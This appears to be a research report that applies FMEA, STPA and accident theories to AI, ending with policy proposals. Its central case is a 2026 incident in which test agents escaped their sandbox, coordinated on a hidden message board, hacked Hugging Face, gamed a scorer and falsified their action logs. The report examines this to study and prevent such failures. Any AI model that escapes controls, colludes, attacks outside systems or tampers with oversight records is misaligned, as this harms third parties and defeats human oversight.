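Based on the scores, the team has no reason to deal with the missed appendicitis first, although its severity rating is twice as high. The ratings are also only ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplying treats it that way. Small rating errors matter too, since raising the occurrence rating for the appendicitis failure from 3 to 4 lifts its score from 168 to 224.

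The same weakness appears in the analysis of image generators in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). Failing to filter sensitive data out of the training set, which could lead the model to reproduce it, scored 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. A filter that also removed harmless data and left the training set too small scored 8 × 7 × 2 = 112. A team working down the list would therefore address the shortage of data before the exposure of sensitive data. This order is partly justified, because the analysts thought a missing filter less likely. A team could still guard against severe failures by reviewing every one with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total.

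### How companies looked for risks in 2022

Two groups of researchers asked people in industry how they look for hazards. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) held eight 30-minute interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, with four people in industry, three consultants and a teacher of AI software engineering. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, most of them for about an hour. These 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination.

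Interviewees in the larger study defined risk differently. Some meant harm to users or society, some a breach of the company's published AI principles, and a few a violation of human rights. A product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. The two methods differ in the same way, since STPA starts from losses and FMEA from failures.

Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews. Staff usually began an assessment by listing possible harms, drawing on research on similar products and on brainstorming. Engineers tested accuracy and sometimes added tests for unfair treatment, designing new ones for each project. After a release, staff had no rigorous way to find harms unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

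Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people, and only one described a formal process that the company tracked. That process had trouble keeping up with frequent changes to the product. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, which someone had to update by hand and which made it hard to trace a hazard to later design work. One company knew of specialized software but would not pay for it.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, and AI companies have published many safety policies since. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to current practice, though the obstacles they describe may well remain.

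### First impressions of the two methods

In the larger study, the interviewer also explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes and each discussion about ten.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What interviewees liked | It gives clear steps for naming failures, causes and checks, and resembles exercises that some already did | It starts with the people affected and what they could lose, and shows how a model fits into a larger decision |
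| What they doubted | It leaves out the social setting unless the analyst already understands it, and a large model has no separate functions to list | Control loops oversimplify social relationships, and it is hard to decide where the system ends |
| What they thought it would require | Guidance on whether to protect the company, its users or society | More coordination between teams, and concepts that most staff don't know |

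Interviewees also questioned how either method would work for a product with no settled use, such as a large language model. Dobbe attributes this problem to the curse of flexibility.

Both methods also require information that interviewees found hard to provide. One research scientist said that staff may not know whether a future harm is 10 or 90 percent likely. If the occurrence rating could be from 2 to 9, a failure with a severity rating of 8 and a detection rating of 7 could score from 112 to 504. STPA avoids that estimate but needs a diagram of the whole system, and another research scientist had found it very difficult to get people in machine learning to draw one.

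Rismani and colleagues report that interviewees strongly agreed that the methods would give risk assessment a useful structure. This is weak evidence, because the interviewees were not safety engineers and had only heard a short introduction from a researcher who was exploring the methods. They also had too little time to comment properly on the last step of STPA, which produces the accident scenarios. Only two were engineers, although engineers would have to do much of the work. The interviewees' doubts about their employers deserve more weight, because they knew their companies well. A product manager said that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person", and others would consider STPA only after seeing concrete evidence of its results.

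FMEA and STPA cannot settle whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make the software slightly safer, but would not answer the objection that nobody should automate this decision.

### Both methods on the same product

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues went further than first impressions and carried out both analyses on three stages in the life of an image generator. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, or 60 to 72 hours for all six, and three colleagues commented on the drafts.

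| Stage | Failures found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the product for storyboards | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and provide little information about the methods, because the lists were illustrative and the analyst chose which steps and control actions to examine.

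The FMEA covered six steps for filtering the training data, such as removing adult images and non-English text. For each step, the analyst considered whether the filter might fail completely, catch too little, catch too much or do something unintended. Twelve of the 22 possible failures had clear social or ethical consequences. In one, the filter for non-English text deleted new English words and words used mainly by particular social groups, so the generator might misinterpret what artists from those groups wrote. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem widely discussed, and their STPA also found it.

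STPA also revealed problems between teams. The staff responsible for ethical risks might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Once the product was finished, the product team might never see the results of the filter that checks generated images, and so might not learn that the model needed adjusting. Staff seldom discuss such problems in public because they concern a company's internal workings.

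The difference between the methods partly reflects how the analyst set them up. The FMEA of the training data covered only the filtering steps. If it had included "agree on the filtering requirements" as a step, it could also have found the late requirements. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily carry over to the other. The overlap is therefore less impressive than if two people had found the same problems independently.

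None of the findings shows that a real product had the fault. Rismani and colleagues compared their lists with published research, which can confirm known problems but not new ones. A developer could easily check for the deleted words by comparing the text before and after filtering.

### Drug scores and face recognition

Jatho and Kroll's group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California chose systems whose mistakes can do more damage. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, applied STPA to software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs and to police face recognition. They had first presented the drug case in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022). Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert analyzed the drug scores, and a team of five analyzed face recognition.

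Every US state monitors prescriptions of certain drugs, and in most states doctors and pharmacists consult a score produced by machine learning. The programs aim to reduce addiction and overdoses, but according to Jatho and colleagues, the score instead predicts the illegal sale or misuse of prescribed drugs. If a doctor refuses a patient painkillers because of a high score, misuse of prescriptions may fall while the patient turns to more dangerous drugs. The programs also rate doctors on all their patients together, which could lead a doctor to turn away someone who needs treatment.

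The analysis also drew on work by the economist Angela Kilby, who studied scores built from similar data. Of the 1 percent of patients with the highest scores, only 11 percent were people the score was meant to find, and they made up 37 percent of all such people. If the software flagged the top 1 percent of 100,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 110 people, wrongly flag about 890, and miss about 190 it was meant to find. Jatho and colleagues conclude that the people and rules around the score have to compensate for errors this common.

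Jatho and colleagues say that, using STPA, they immediately found the mismatch between the score and its purpose, which had taken earlier researchers substantial work to find. But those researchers had already published their finding, so the team may have known what to look for. Jatho and colleagues also point out that overdose deaths rose nationally as the programs spread and prescribing fell. This fits their scenario but doesn't confirm it, because illegally made fentanyl was spreading in the same years.

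For face recognition, the team identified 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. They treated the development team as a controller whose decisions are control actions. One such action is defining measures of social and ethical success, and omitting it is an unsafe control action that can lead to a wrongful arrest warrant. In one scenario, the software matches a photograph to the wrong person, a witness mistakenly agrees, and police arrest the lookalike. The team also calculated that software with 99.9 percent accuracy would misidentify about 5,400 people if police used it to search for each of New York City's 5.4 million adults.

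Jatho and colleagues write that the method produces such scenarios "mechanically", but their account of the work suggests otherwise. They spent a lot of time moving between levels of detail, and found it hard to decide what counted as a controller, partly because machine learning software has no ordinary specification. They acknowledge that the results depend on the participants' expertise, and credit the sociologist with improving both analyses. A software company without a sociologist or an STPA expert might find far fewer scenarios.

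The researchers had no access to the real scoring or police systems, so they worked from manuals, patents, testimony and published research. These sources were enough to analyse each system's purpose and general design, but not to determine whether a police department already had the missing safeguards or whether its officers followed them.

### What stops teams from doing the analysis

In both interview studies, interviewees described obstacles that a better method would not remove. Companies reward product teams for launches and research teams for papers, so both can see a risk assessment as a delay. A research scientist imagined a product team replying that the work was "nice, but it doesn't align with how I'm being measured". In some companies, teams could choose whether to go through ethics review. The people who found a problem often had no power to fix it, and some fixes would take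 months or years.

Responsibility was unclear too. A product manager could not say whether researchers or product managers should check that a test set was representative. A program manager described teams that tried to assess risks without guidance and worried about being liable if they got it wrong. Martelaro and colleagues heard of organizations that were discouraged from looking for hazards, to avoid culpability. Such an organization would fear an FMEA table, because it proves that staff had thought of a failure before the release.

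The same fear may have affected the research. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people through personal contacts and referrals and interviewed eight, two of whom asked to see the questions beforehand so that someone could approve them. The people who refused may have worked at companies with more to hide, or they may have been busy.

The analysis often involved too few kinds of people. One interviewee said that a designer was usually left out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer said that other engineers kept details from the safety team because they thought the team was not technical enough. Leaving people out and withholding details especially harm STPA, which depends on knowledge from several teams.

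Speed was the most practical obstacle. One interviewee tried a new hazard analysis method they had developed at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that by the time a team finishes reviewing a product, it has to start again. A consultant suspected that some organizations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer employees, which would make the analysis one of the meaningless rituals that Kroll and colleagues warn about.

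Martelaro and colleagues also heard about a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. This encourages reporting, but an employee whose warning led to a repair that prevented the failure would get nothing. A company could avoid this by paying when a warning leads to a design change.

Both groups of researchers recruited through their own networks, so neither sample is representative of the industry. Most people in the larger study worked for big multinational companies and lived in North America. The later study also built on the earlier one. Still, interviewees at several companies described similar pressures and had little reason to invent them.

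### Asking a language model to do the listing

Some researchers have tried using AI to make safety analysis faster. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help apply a modified STPA to a simple assistant that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 kinds of people or organizations that the assistant could affect, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Identifying hazards from the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision and designed safeguards for three of them.

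Some of the results were useful. One hazard on the list was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without systematic analysis. When they checked their proposed safeguards, they noticed that they had designed a monitoring dashboard without making anyone responsible for looking at it.

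Listing this many hazards takes little work, but a person still has to judge them. At two minutes each, reviewing 1,159 hazards would take almost 39 hours. Merging them first saves time but may hide an important one. Some entries are not hazards in Leveson's sense. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing feature, and the nearest hazard would be that the system gives bad advice for weeks without anyone noticing. One suggested safeguard, connecting users' social media accounts for more personal recommendations, would create a new risk to their privacy.

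Hong and colleagues recognize that developers must still judge which hazards are important. Their example doesn't show whether developers without safety training can do this, because the researchers made the judgments themselves. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a similar tool but leaves it to future work to study whether engineers trust the results and adopt the tool.

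AI-assisted safety tools can also introduce faults. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools and identifies hazards such as a tool emailing a report before anyone has resolved its errors. Someone could also steer the analysis by tampering with the product's description. The paper treats STPA's cost, rather than its value, as the main limit on its use. That may be right, but the evidence from AI products doesn't yet establish STPA's value.

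### Adoption and results

None of these works measures how many AI companies use FMEA or STPA. Hong and colleagues say that developers rarely adopt the two methods, but give no count. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues found only a handful of published examples of STPA applied to AI and its social harms. Published examples are a poor guide to how many companies use the method, because a company that analyses its own products has little reason to publish the results.

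There is even less evidence that the methods prevent harm from AI products. In the case studies, researchers led the analysis and stopped once they had a list of hazards or suggested safeguards. They did not follow a product after release or compare it with a similar one that had not been analyzed this way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that STPA could inform risk assessments better than unstructured analysis, even when a developer doesn't aim for a highly reliable safety case. But a team that spent 10 to 12 hours on careful brainstorming might find many of the same hazards.

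Rismani and colleagues credit safety engineering with greatly reducing accidents in aviation and medical devices, which gives some reason for optimism. But they note that regulations and organizations changed at the same time. Those changes may account for much of the reduction.

A direct test of STPA would choose at random which products get the analysis, then count serious incidents in both groups. If 20 percent of products had a serious incident within a year and STPA cut that to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 products in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies would agree to such a trial, and many incidents would never become public.

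For a cheaper test, researchers could collect the plans for past products that later caused harm, along with plans for similar products that did not, and give them to analysts who don't know what happened. Some analysts would use STPA, some FMEA and some only discussion, all for the same number of hours. Each would name the ten hazards they would fix first. The limit of ten matters because a list of 1,159 hazards is likely to include almost anything that later goes wrong.

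## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face read through each theory

Few AI accidents are documented well enough to test these theories against. One exception is the attack of July 2026, in which AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 and summarized its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

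### What happened

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by an OpenAI model.

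| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note on a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents gain internet access they should not have. Around this time, an internal team notices both the access and the messages |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. They find the improvised message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
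| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity crashes the shared service. Responders find that agents had taken administrator control, and OpenAI rebuilds the service, which erases the messages |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
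| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained login credentials and some internal data.

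The agents were trying to pass the test and soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they inferred from a published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60, and about 30 were mainly searching for solutions or other agents' records. The motives overlapped, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classification closely. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. The scorer checked only the flag, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

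In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part for that reason, but most went ahead. The transcripts do not support an earlier July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents may not have considered their actions cheating.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but their work did not cover OpenAI's own safeguards and response. Information about the company's decisions therefore comes from the company itself. This limits any reading that depends on how its staff behaved.

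### Was it a normal accident?

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, came out on August 17, nine days before the investigations. It compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's self-copying program that spread out of his control to some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. It argues that complex technology will inevitably fail, but does not examine whether OpenAI's test had complex interactions or tight coupling.

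The commentary contains some errors. It says the truth emerged "weeks later during a conference talk", but OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face reported the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the talk, on August 5, first revealed the message board. The commentary also claims that Perrow did not consider that society might accept the consequences of normal accidents, but he did, in his category of technologies to tolerate and improve. It quotes an OpenAI executive, Dean Ball, on agents operating "undetected for weeks", although OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' messages in late May and again on June 27.

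The following comparison with Perrow's criteria is this report's, not the Foundation's. The interactions were certainly complex. A single shared service connected thousands of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, which is Perrow's common-mode problem. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Its staff also had to infer what was happening from indirect signs, such as unusual network scanning and a crashed service. On July 17, before anyone involved knew that the attack came from OpenAI's own test, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

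The case for tight coupling is weaker. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face on July 11, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. But by then three days had passed since the agents regained internet access, and two weeks since on-call staff had advised against stopping the run. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, OpenAI had enough slack to stop the process and accept a delay, but did not use it.

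By Perrow's narrow standard, the attack was probably not a normal accident. He excluded avoidable accidents such as Challenger, and staff had seen agents break out twice before the tests resumed. The best evidence that it was one came after OpenAI closed the route that agents had used to take control of the service. Within two days, the agents had found another way to the internet. Downer warned that the same pattern can follow accident investigations.

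### Was it normalized deviance?

Barkett and colleagues mention the attack once, in their discussion of false assurance from past success, as a sign that the danger is "no longer hypothetical". They do not examine any decision at OpenAI, and they concede they have no conclusive evidence. Applying Vaughan's concept to the dates above goes beyond their analysis.

OpenAI's standard was that agents in many of its tests should have no internet access and no contact with one another. The internal team saw agents violate both parts in late May, and the violations continued through June. The June 27 advice comes closest to NASA's acceptance of damaged seals, because responders knew about the message board and the run continued. OpenAI has not published its reasons. The staff may have grown used to agents misbehaving in tests, or they may have thought the activity could not spread.

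Other facts fit normalization badly. By OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the July 5 crash did not know the message board existed, so they can't have come to accept it. Their not knowing is an example of structural secrecy, one of the four mechanisms Barkett and colleagues describe, rather than normalization. Responders also treated the agents' administrator access as a serious breach as soon as they found it. The whole sequence took about two months, compared with several years at NASA.

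Cheating itself is a better candidate. OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem, present in all of today's most advanced language models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. People who routinely deal with small cheats might well classify a message board as another one. This is a guess, but it could be checked against the notes from late May and June 27.

The agents' reasoning shows what looks like normalization of deviance. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike NASA's managers, who believed they were following the rules, this agent had just written that it was not following them.

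### What a high-reliability organization might have noticed

Weick and Sutcliffe's five attributes are another way to sort the early signals. The sorting below illustrates their ideas and is not their own judgment of the case.

An organization preoccupied with failure would have investigated the first lapses, including a near miss with Hugging Face more than six weeks before the July break-in. On May 13 and 26, agents in training runs used Hugging Face access tokens that someone had left exposed on the internet, and on May 26 they created a repository on the company's site. OpenAI found no evidence that this led to the July attack and does not say when its staff first learned of the May incidents.

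Reluctance to simplify applies most directly to the restart. In early July, responders treated the problem as a software security hole and repaired it. But the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, and had received rewards for probing its surroundings. OpenAI later found that such probing had increased during training. On July 7 it restarted the tests with the same model on a repaired service, which left part of the cause in place.

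Judged by the other attributes, OpenAI had gaps in monitoring and communication. It was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models, but not in these tests, so nobody followed the work as it happened. An internal team knew about the messages in May and responders knew in June, but this information did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. OpenAI showed more resilience once it understood the situation. In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

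The agents did not behave like members of a high-reliability organization either. Dietterich wanted AI systems to report anomalies to the people they work with. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. One noted that there was no user to notify, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. An agent that came across wrongdoing had no obvious way to report it, and providing one would be easy.

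Hindsight makes all these signals look clearer than they were. OpenAI runs a very large number of agents and has not said how many odd events its staff investigated and rightly dismissed that summer. Even so, the message board is a stronger warning than a stuck valve, because agents that can talk to each other and reach the internet have already broken the test's basic rules.

### Which constraints were missing

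In STAMP's terms, the loss is harm to outsiders, and the hazard is that agents able to hack can act on systems outside the test. The table lists constraints that would have prevented or limited this hazard. It is based on OpenAI's account and is not a published analysis.

| Constraint | State in July 2026 | OpenAI's later change |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach outside systems | Present, but failed: controls blocked direct access and left indirect routes | Separate layers of network isolation |
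| Agents on different tasks cannot communicate | Intended, but the shared service let them leave messages | Removed the service from the test environment; is building training that teaches models to distrust unauthorized instructions |
| Someone monitors agents' behaviour | Missing for these tests | Automated monitoring of reasoning, which alerts staff |
| A test stops when agents break its limits, and restarts only when staff know why | Not enforced on June 27 or July 7 | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false; clearer rules on who may approve a restart |
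| An agent can give up on an impossible task | Missing | Rewards for agents that identify broken tasks or stop safely |

The control loops also contained two mistaken process models. OpenAI's leaders thought a service had been compromised, when their own agents were looking for a way out. The agents assumed that the scorer would check their methods. Had they known it would not, they could have submitted their flags for full marks without attacking Hugging Face, though the scorer would still have rewarded cheating. The underlying fault was a flawed requirement of the kind Leveson describes, because the instructions demanded a particular method but the scorer rewarded only the result.

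OpenAI's evidence that its repairs work is encouraging but preliminary. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident. It also found that models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. This supports Dobbe's view that safety depends on more than the model. But that reduction would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because a hundredfold cut in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and it took only one agent to find the way in.

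The theories differ more over whether these repairs will last than over what went wrong. Under STAMP, the repairs are the right kind of fix, provided that someone enforces each constraint. Vaughan's work suggests watching the 30-minute rule, because staff may start to relax it after a run of false alarms. Perrow would have expected the new layers of control to create new interactions.

### Agents that look for a way out

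The theories grew out of work on machinery with no goals, which is an obvious objection to all these readings. Unlike a stuck valve, OpenAI's agents tried another route when engineers made a repair. They also searched for weaknesses and combined them, so the failures that let them reach Hugging Face did not coincide by chance.

A made-up example shows how much sharing discoveries changes the odds. Suppose that escaping a test requires three weaknesses, and that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any one of them. An agent working alone finds all three once in a billion attempts. If 10,000 isolated agents try, the chance that at least one escapes is about 1 in 100,000. If the agents share what they find, different agents can find different weaknesses, and the chance that together they find all three is about 99.99 percent.

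The agents found one weakness, kept what they gained from it, and worked on the next. This is a problem for one of OpenAI's own lessons, that independent controls force a group of agents to defeat all of them at once. Independent barriers help mainly if someone notices when the first one fails.

There are still paths to disaster that designers cannot foresee, as Perrow argued. He expected accidents along them to be rare, but thousands of agents searching for such a path make it much easier to find.

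Defenders of system safety can reply that their method never assumed a system's parts were passive. STAMP's controllers include people, and people pursue goals, as the Torrey Canyon's captain did when he tried to catch the tide. Analysts could have modeled the ExploitGym agent as a controller and asked what it might do if its task were impossible. Even without predicting the attack on Hugging Face, they could have seen that the agent should have a safe way to stop.

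The reply is enough to draw the diagram, but the usual remedies are harder to apply. In many of Leveson's examples, the controller had bad information and better feedback would have helped. But these agents had good information about the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The constraints therefore have to hold against a controller that understands and works around them, a problem closer to security than to traditional accident prevention.

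Feedback is also a difficulty because agents can tamper with it. The agents developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, hoping to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

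## What regulators should do if accidents are normal

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could repair the test that had gone wrong. Regulators have a harder job, because they have to write rules for accidents that haven't happened yet. Researchers who apply accident theories to AI suggest rules that would act at different points, from the decision to build a system to the hours after it fails. Only some of these suggestions follow closely from the researchers' explanations of why accidents happen.

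### Loosening and simplifying systems

Maas traces normal accidents to complexity, tight coupling and competition, and mostly advises regulators to reduce them. He wants regulators to look for ways to loosen a system's coupling or make its AI less opaque. He also wants them to limit an AI's speed or autonomy outside the setting its designers intended, and to encourage operators to use different kinds of AI. He calls these ideas "largely speculative", but thinks AI has one advantage over nuclear plants because people can reconfigure it more easily.

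Adding slack, such as a delay before a system acts, follows most directly from Maas's diagnosis. It needs a regulator because it is expensive for a company that does it alone. A trading firm that waits a second before each order loses business to faster firms, but no firm falls behind when an exchange pauses trading for everyone, as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did for five seconds during the 2010 flash crash. A regulator can't prevent this disadvantage when a rival is outside its reach, as a foreign military is. Maas's limit on speed is also narrower than his diagnosis requires, since the trading algorithms in the flash crash were working in the setting their designers intended.

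Using a variety of models protects against a shared flaw. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance a year of developing a fault that disables every product built on it. If all the hospitals in a country use one model, there is a 1 percent chance a year that they all lose it. If five unrelated models each serve a fifth of the hospitals, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 1 in 10 billion, but the chance of losing at least one rises to about 5 percent. During these more frequent partial failures, the unaffected hospitals could help the others. The benefit shrinks if the models share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. Variety also doesn't prevent systems from interacting badly, as algorithms from many different firms did in the flash crash.

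Maas would justify such measures with the precautionary principle, the idea in international law that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. The principle suits a danger of unknown size, but it fits less well with his claim that accidents are inevitable, because a regulator who is sure that accidents will happen doesn't need it to justify acting.

### Safeguards that add their own risks

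Regulators often respond to an accident by requiring another safeguard. Maas warns that safety devices can cause accidents, and that people may take more risks when they trust such a device. These warnings apply to rules that require more safeguards, as do Sagan's and Hagen's doubts about backup parts.

A series of sensible rules can go too far. Suppose a system has ten accidents in every 10,000 months of operation. Each new safeguard halves the accidents from the original causes, but causes one accident of its own in the same period.

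| Safeguards | Accidents from original causes | Accidents caused by safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |

The third safeguard barely helps and the fourth makes the system more dangerous, even though each does its job against the original faults. A real regulator wouldn't know these numbers, because serious accidents are too rare to measure them, but could ask whether a measure adds a part or removes one. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends designing hazards out of systems, which reduces the need for controls. An agent without a password for the payment system can't misuse that system, so nobody has to maintain a monitor to check for misuse.

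Rules can have side effects too. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats regulation as part of the complex system it governs and argues that the worst harms often arise indirectly, as people adapt to the rules. For example, if a law imposed strict duties on any agent that can spend more than $10,000, a company might replace one agent with five that each have a lower limit. The company would then have the problem that Ma and colleagues found in their complaints workflow.

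Lawmakers often rely on a person to approve or supervise the AI's decisions. Maas thinks that without broader measures, this person at best becomes a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame, and at worst introduces new errors. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), a law review article about rare AI disasters, Kolt adds that human oversight doesn't scale. Checking a million decisions a day at thirty seconds each would take about 8,300 hours of work a day, or more than 1,000 full-time workers. Kolt also worries that the cost would put AI services out of reach of people who can't afford a human professional.

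Maas accepts that human review can still work where decisions are slow, as in criminal sentencing. A regulator could require evidence that the reviewer has the time, information and authority to refuse. One test would be to add known errors to the review queue. If a reviewer catches only two out of fifty, the review mainly gives the company someone to blame. Maas also hopes researchers can find arrangements in which the machine or the operator may fail, but never both at once. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such protection, because they trusted the software when it was wrong.

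### Reports, investigators and outside evaluators

Barkett and colleagues think organizations drift into disaster as they get used to warning signs. Most of their proposals would show the signs to people who are not used to them, or give those people power:

- Staff report problems anonymously and without punishment, as in the aviation program that Perrow admired.
- An independent body investigates accidents and publishes its findings in full. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from both the airlines and the aviation regulator.
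- Outside evaluators test models without needing the developer's cooperation, and someone other than the developer pays them.
- A company has to show positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and the people who can halt it don't answer to those who want to ship it.

They want company managers to answer safety objections in writing. They also recommend the "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine, before a release, that it has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure.

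Incident reporting is a better remedy for secrecy than for drift. People report what seems abnormal to them, so they tend to stop reporting deviance once it seems normal. NASA's engineers did document the O-ring damage thoroughly, but the shuttle kept flying. Maas also wants companies to share incident reports, although he noted that near misses with AI can be hard to recognize. Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, whereas thousands of pilots might have filed a given report about a confusing map. A report about 1,200 test agents sharing a message board would immediately identify its source.

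The case for an independent investigator follows more directly from the view that accidents are normal, and the Hugging Face attack shows the need for one. A body like the NTSB could have examined OpenAI's safeguards and response, which the outside account by Wijk and colleagues left out. But investigation can't be the only protection because, as Barkett and colleagues concede, a large enough AI failure might be irreversible or too hard to understand, so that nobody could learn from it.

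A proposal for "affirmative safety", described in the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), also calls for positive evidence. Developers would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, as nuclear operators do. But evidence for very low accident rates takes decades to collect, so developers would have to rely largely on arguments about design. Regulators could end up collecting documents that nobody can check, the kind of empty ritual that *Unsafe at any AUC* warns about. Barkett and colleagues have a similar worry about their own advice. They doubt that new rules alone would stop drift, because it happens among people who follow the rules.

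### Rules for the system around the model

In February 2025, Dobbe criticized the EU's draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. He holds that safety is a property of a whole system, not of a model alone. He objected that separate working groups were writing the code's technical and non-technical parts, although accidents often arise when technical and non-technical factors interact. He also thought product safety standards would suit large companies, because they could certify a model once for all its uses. He called for further measures to complement the standards and offered system safety as a blueprint, but did not draft any rules.

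For the hospital triage assistant, a product standard could set a minimum accuracy for the model. A rule for the whole system could also require the hospital to decide who rechecks waiting patients and how often, which the software vendor can't decide for it. That would have addressed the lapse that left a bleeding man untreated for hours.

The final code, which the EU published in July 2025, calls for companies to assign responsibility for risks and promote a healthy risk culture, as well as to test their models. This moves somewhat towards Dobbe's position, but the code applies only to companies that make models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends rules aimed at these companies, on the grounds that a general-purpose model's abilities can be dangerous whatever its intended use. Proponents of system safety can accept this argument for knowledge about biological weapons, but they can't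 accept a model's certificate as evidence that a hospital is safe.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* also takes a sociotechnical view. It favors measures that prevent harm over measures that make one component less hazardous. It argues that companies that own AI models should not manage the risks alone, because other organizations may know more about a particular setting and be more independent.

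### Preparing for events that nobody predicts

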